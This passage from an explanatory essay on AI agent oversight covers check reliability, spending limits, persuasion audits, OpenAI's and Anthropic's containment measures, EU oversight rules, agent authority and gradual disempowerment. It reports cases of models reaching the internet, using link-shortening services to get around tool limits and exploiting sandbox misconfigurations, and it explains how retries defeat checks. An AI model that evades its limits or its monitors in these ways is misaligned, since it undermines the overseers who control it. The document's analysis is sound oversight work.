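Improving the check to catch 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the chance that at least one of ten gets through to about 10 per cent. But if the agent made 116 attempts, the chance would return to 69 per cent, so for an agent that runs all year, a better check mostly delays the first attempt that gets through.

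The ten attempts are all dangerous, and a well-behaved agent might take months to make that many. They may also not be independent. If an agent repeats the same action ten times and the check judges it the same way each time, either all ten get through or none do, and the chance that any do is only 11 per cent. The average number that get through is 1.1 whether or not the attempts are independent, so with repeated actions the firm would have fewer but worse incidents. Agents that are blocked usually try something different, which makes the attempts more independent and makes it more likely that at least one succeeds.

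Now suppose that the agent has a payment account with a $500 daily limit, which the bank enforces. If nobody notices a problem for three days, the most it can spend is:

3 × $500 = $1,500

The maximum is the same whether the check on individual payments catches 99 per cent of the bad ones or none. Monitoring affects only the number of days, so if somebody reads the log on the first evening, the maximum falls to $500.

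A check is still worth having, because the maximum is not the usual loss. If the agent attempts five bad payments of $100 each day and the check blocks 89 per cent of them, the average loss over three days is:

15 × $100 × 0.11 = $165

If the agent tries again after every refusal, the loss will climb towards the $1,500 limit. The check makes a loss less likely, and the limit caps its size. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI makes a similar distinction between monitoring, which detects bad behaviour, alignment, which makes it less likely, and security measures, which restrict what a system can reach.

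Limits on an agent's spending and access also leave gaps. Twenty agents, each with a daily limit of $500, could spend $30,000 in three days. A small payment can also do more than $500 worth of harm if it buys a stolen password. An agent with a read-only account can't delete files, but it can still leak what it reads. Any agent with enough access to be useful could misuse some of it, so the firm has to rely on checks for whatever the limits still allow.

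### Controls on persuasion

Restricting access does little to limit the influence of an assistant whose only output is a memo. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. A furniture firm that deploys agents should probably do the same.

The easiest control is disclosure. Users should know that they are dealing with an AI, and they should know who wrote its instructions and whether anyone profits from its recommendations. The EU's AI Act requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. But disclosure may not make people harder to persuade. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot that argued openly moved opinion about ten times as far as the covert one. Disclosure mainly helps people decide when to get a second opinion.

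Auditors can test what a model promotes. For the purchasing assistant, an auditor could write 200 pairs of equally good quotes, randomly assign the supplier names Alder and Birch within each pair, and count how often the assistant recommends each supplier. An unbiased assistant would choose Birch about 100 times. If it chose Birch 120 times, the auditor should suspect a bias, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one audit in 100. No single customer could detect such a bias from a few reasonable-looking orders. The auditor should use realistic requests, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and repeat the audit after each update. Even a good audit will miss a bias on a subject that nobody thought to test.

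Limits on speed and length have some experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters by making it write as briefly and slowly as they did. A firm would not want these limits on routine questions, but it could apply them when the assistant asks for something, such as more access, a bigger budget or a new contract. It could limit the request to one page, require a source for each claim, and wait until the next morning to decide. Nobody has tested whether one night is long enough for an opinion change to fade. The changes in those experiments had mostly faded when the researchers checked at least five months later.

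Passing the page to a colleague who has not discussed the matter with the assistant is probably a better safeguard, since the assistant then has to convince someone who has seen only one page of its argument. To resist coercion, the firm mostly needs another way to do the assistant's work. An assistant that stops processing orders has much less leverage over a manager who can still telephone the supplier.

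### How OpenAI and Anthropic contain their own models

AI companies have to oversee models that are more capable and less tested than any on the market. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

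In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Five years earlier, it had trained WebGPT on the live web. OpenAI now uses three nested barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It continually tests them by having groups of its strongest models try to get out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

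People can also stop a job themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. Output also halts if the central system fails.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the job, so a faster switch would have made little difference. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had described a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would halt any flagged process unless staff could establish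 within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Applied strictly, that rule would have ended the September job after about 45 minutes. The automatic stop should be faster still, provided that the monitor detects the problem.

Isolation matters less once OpenAI's employees start using a model in their work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code, its internal systems and its Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. It first tests whether the model tends to get around security restrictions. Employees who use its coding agent, Codex, normally have to use a reviewer that refers risky actions back to them, and OpenAI monitors especially for data leaving the company. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

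OpenAI depends more on checks and on the model's own good behaviour as the model's access grows. Customers could not use the model without that access, but it makes the worst case hardest to limit at the stages where the model can affect the most people.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

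In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. This behaviour illustrates why Anthropic might prefer to disconnect the models from the internet altogether. A developer can block such services one at a time, but disconnecting a model rules out all of them. But an offline evaluation reveals less about how Claude behaves online, where customers use it.

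Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task ends after the first detected attempt, the agent can't keep trying until it finds a method the classifier misses. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a blocked agent can usually try another way. In a review of recent evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, though models had made use of mistakes in how staff had configured it.

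Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays in its research, which gives companies with weaker safeguards an advantage.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these safeguards and are the source of nearly everything known about them. Some developers will also have a legal duty under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that this bias is a real obstacle.

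The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. It would cover an agent that screened job applicants, as Luna did for its shop in San Francisco, if the agent operated in the EU. It probably would not cover an assistant that orders varnish, even after 2027.

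Since August, European officials have been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Such an order would work best against a model that runs on its developer's own computers. It could not remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

### Whose authority does an agent use?

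When the purchasing assistant orders varnish, the firm holds the legal right to place the order. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs no entitlement of its own, because users exercise their existing entitlement through it. They compare the agent to a browser, and to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. They conclude that people who may use an online service themselves should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it for them.

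The same reasoning limits what the agent may do. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent owes the person it represents loyalty, care and obedience, and must not exceed its authority. Pattison and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that also collects training data for the company that made it. The user never authorised that collection, so the user's right to visit the shop does not cover it.

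Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, add that the user must be able to withdraw the authority at any time, and that this authority can never exceed what the user's own account allows. They use an economic model to compare who should decide whether an agent may operate an account. If the platform decides, it can shut out useful agents after users and developers have invested in them, so both groups invest too little. If the user decides, the agent's developer may neglect safety because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour certification, in which a platform must admit agents that meet standards for authorisation, record-keeping and security, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute. How well certification would work depends largely on whether the certifier can recognise an unsafe agent.

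American courts may not accept that a user's permission is enough for an agent to act on a platform. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that use Amazon's shopping site for customers. Pattison and colleagues interpret the court's preliminary injunction as a step towards requiring agents to have authorisation from both the user and the platform. If that becomes settled law, an agent's use of an account could be unauthorised even when the user willingly handed it over.

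The analogy with human agents is also incomplete, because software cannot owe a duty or pay damages. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who approves something can be questioned and punished, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has decided in advance who is. Agents also produce work faster than meetings and audits can handle, and anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to influence it. Naming an owner for each agent's account would at least settle who is responsible for it inside the firm.

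### When people approve every grant

People could lose control of important decisions even if everything described so far worked perfectly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems fill more of these roles at lower cost, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. These effects can also reinforce one another, for example when companies made rich by AI lobby for rules that favour more automation.

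At the furniture firm, this might begin with a limit of £5,000 per order. A competitor allows its assistant £50,000 and delivers a week sooner, so the firm raises its own limit to match. The next year the assistant negotiates contracts, and the year after that it decides which products to make. The manager approves each change, the logs are complete, and the assistant never exceeds its permissions. Least privilege does not prevent any of this, because a larger task needs more access.

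The firm can legally withdraw every one of these grants, but doing so gets harder each year as employees who knew how to buy varnish leave, and a firm that withdraws alone falls behind its competitors. It could slow this down by running without the assistant for a week every few months. The firm would preserve some skills and learn how dependent it had become, but it would have to pay for the exercise, and its competitors might not do the same.

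Pattison and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that agents could give ordinary people more power. A person's agent could compare terms, challenge unfair charges and organise complaints with other customers, which now takes time or money that most people don't have. This is plausible for dealings between customers and online platforms. It is less convincing for workers, whose bargaining power comes from employers needing their labour. It also requires agents to serve their users faithfully, a problem that Pattison and colleagues accept is still unsolved.

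Even if an assistant served the manager faithfully and, when asked, gave an accurate warning of a gradual loss of control, the manager might still have to expand its authority to keep the firm in business. Good advice to each firm separately does not solve this coordination problem. Governments can sometimes solve such problems by binding all competitors at once, as they do with drug safety. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for AI, including requiring people to make certain critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But countries also compete with one another, so a government under the same pressure as the manager might hesitate to adopt them.

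Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and there is little evidence that it has begun. Stein's figures, for example, show that developers are installing more tools that let agents act, but not that people are losing the ability to overrule them. Still, the overseer of a single agent cannot see the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. To detect it, a regulator would have to find out how many furniture makers let the same assistant choose their suppliers, and how many of them could still place an order without it.
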